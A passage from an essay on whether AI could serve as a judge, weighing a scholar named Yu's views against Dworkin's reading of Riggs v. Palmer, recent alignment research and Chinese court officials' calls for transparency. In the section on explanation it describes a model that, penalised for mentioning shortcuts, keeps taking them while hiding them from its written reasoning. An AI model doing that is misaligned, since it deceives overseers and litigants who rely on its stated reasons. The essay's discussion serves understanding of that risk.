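Yu did not name the case, but it is almost certainly *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer, aged sixteen, poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his property and might have changed the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers. Judge Robert Earl, writing for the majority, held that Elmer could not inherit because no one may profit from his own wrong. Two judges dissented, arguing that the legislature had settled the rules for wills and that the criminal law was already punishing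 Elmer.

Earl's maxim differs slightly from unjust enrichment, a doctrine that makes people give back unfair gains made at someone else's expense. The interviewer may have introduced the difference. Some lawyers do explain such cases through unjust enrichment, saying that the killer becomes the owner but has to hold the property for the other heirs.

Yu translated Dworkin's last book and has written at least three articles on him. Dworkin made *Riggs* famous, using it to argue that the law contains principles as well as rules. A rule either applies or does not, while a principle has weight, and a judge has to balance it against others. On this view, the principle the court relied on was already part of the law, so the court did not override the law for moral reasons.

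In Yu's version of the story, by contrast, the law favoured the murderer and morality corrected it. He also said that moral questions have no definitive right or wrong answers, though the answers must fit the fundamental principles of human nature. Dworkin thought that even hard legal cases usually have right answers.

This disagreement affects what a machine could do. If the principle was already in the law, in earlier judgments and maxims, a system that had learned from enough legal texts might find it, but if the principle came from human nature, the texts might not be enough.

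The case also shows the limits of the logic Yu started with. Elmer's claim was defeasible, meaning that he would inherit under the valid will unless something defeated the claim. A symbolic system could handle this easily once someone had written in an exception for murderers. No such exception had been written in 1889, and the court's achievement was to recognize that there should be one.

### Can a machine make moral judgements?

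Yu has said that current technology cannot comprehend the complexities of human moral reasoning. In the university's paraphrase, he also makes the bolder claim that machines can never replicate human qualities such as empathy and morality. A technological realist should be wary of the bolder claim, since it is a prediction about every future technology.

The modest claim was reasonable in 2023 but is harder to defend now. *Riggs* is no longer a good test, because so many textbooks discuss it that a model could repeat the answer, so evidence from less familiar situations is better. Kutasov and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved test scores, but it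 did not improve results on separate audits. The models trained to give advice seem to have learned more than a set of approved answers.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a serious weakness for a court, because moral judgement matters most in cases nobody foresaw.

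Yu would probably reply that a model can behave well without understanding why, because moral judgement depends on feeling for other people. This is an inference from his other interests, including a book on the "philosophy of the heart" that he was working on in 2023. The book was meant to cover society, law, morality and human nature, and to describe a society that nurtures people's emotional needs. His reply would be strongest if a lack of feeling led to worse decisions. If a machine decided new cases as well as a good judge, he would need a different argument, perhaps that people deserve to have a human decide their case.

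### Can it explain itself?

His complaint about opacity has held up better. In 2023 he said that most algorithms were "black boxes" that gave answers without explaining how they reached them, and that the technology for explaining them was not yet mature. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explanation he wanted.

A model's written reasoning is not always a true account of how it reached its result. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. A litigant could then get a fluent explanation that leaves out what produced the result.

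Human judges also sometimes give reasons that are not their real ones. The stated reasons are still useful, because the losing side can attack them on appeal and a bad argument can fail whatever the judge was thinking. An AI's written argument could be useful in the same way on questions of law. It would be less useful when the problem is a hidden factor, for instance if the system had relied on a defendant's race without mentioning it.

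Court officials in China now share Yu's concern. At a Supreme People's Court seminar in September 2026, Wu Jinshui, president of one of Shanghai's intermediate courts, said that AI should assist judges but never replace them, and called for transparent algorithms, as China Daily reported in *Experts stress key role of AI in judicial field, but warn of risks* (2026). Huang Meiling, of the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law, made the more practical suggestion that courts should tell the parties what part AI played in their case and let them challenge its output. Parties could do so even if nobody could fully explain the model, although it would be harder for them to know what to challenge.
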